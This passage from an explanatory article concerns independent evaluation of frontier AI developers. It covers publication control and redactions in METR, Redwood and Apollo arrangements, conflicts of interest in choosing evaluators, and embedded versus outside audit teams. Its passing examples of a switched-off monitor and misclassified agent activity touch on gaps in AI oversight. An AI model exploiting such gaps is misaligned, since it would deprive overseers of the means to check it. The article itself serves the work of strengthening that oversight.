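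### Who controls the report

Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over full reports, only redaction of confidential information.

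Companies can leave an evaluator's conclusion intact and still remove the evidence for it. On November 5, METR reported that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The work drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, but redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a serious reason, but outsiders can't judge how much of the redacted text it covers.

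Whether evaluators can tell readers that something is missing depends on their terms with the developer. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood produced a 61-page internal report but could publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose redactions. Apollo's terms are better. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

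Apollo's terms are stricter about conversations. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the logs. Otherwise, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm some information and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't disclose that the monitor was off.

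Even a contract that fully protects evaluators' right to publish won't make them fully independent if they rely on the company's goodwill for their next visit. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in future had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stood by their findings.

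### A few insiders or many outsiders

AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* describes a public letter in which more than 100 researchers set minimum conditions for independence. Under these conditions, AI companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, since Tom's Guide reports that it has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly, which the letter rules out only if payment depends on the findings. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

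METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. So few organisations are qualified that almost any evaluator will have some connection to the companies or their staff. The companies also choose which evaluators get access.

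Very few people are involved. The March pilot had one evaluator, the summer pilot two, the Hugging Face investigation three, and Apollo's team will have six. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also leave fewer evaluators for each lab and make the labs harder to compare.

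Goyal and colleagues contrast such arrangements with a large body of auditors who have less access and more independence. Suppose an embedded team has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw and each outside team has a 30% chance. If the outside teams' failures are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three teams finds the flaw ($1 - 0.7^3 = 0.657$). Adding teams would help much less if they all used the same methods. For a flaw like the misclassified agent activity at Anthropic, an outside team's chance is close to zero, so adding more outside teams would not make up for the lack of someone working inside the company.

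Developers can offer both remote and on-site access. Remote services open to dozens of vetted groups could handle many of the questions that need activations or fine-tuning, leaving the scarce on-site places for people who need to inspect live systems, training records and staff decisions. NDIF and Tinker show that remote access of this kind works for open-weight models. For closed models, developers would still have to decide what each experiment may return and let outsiders choose their own experiments.
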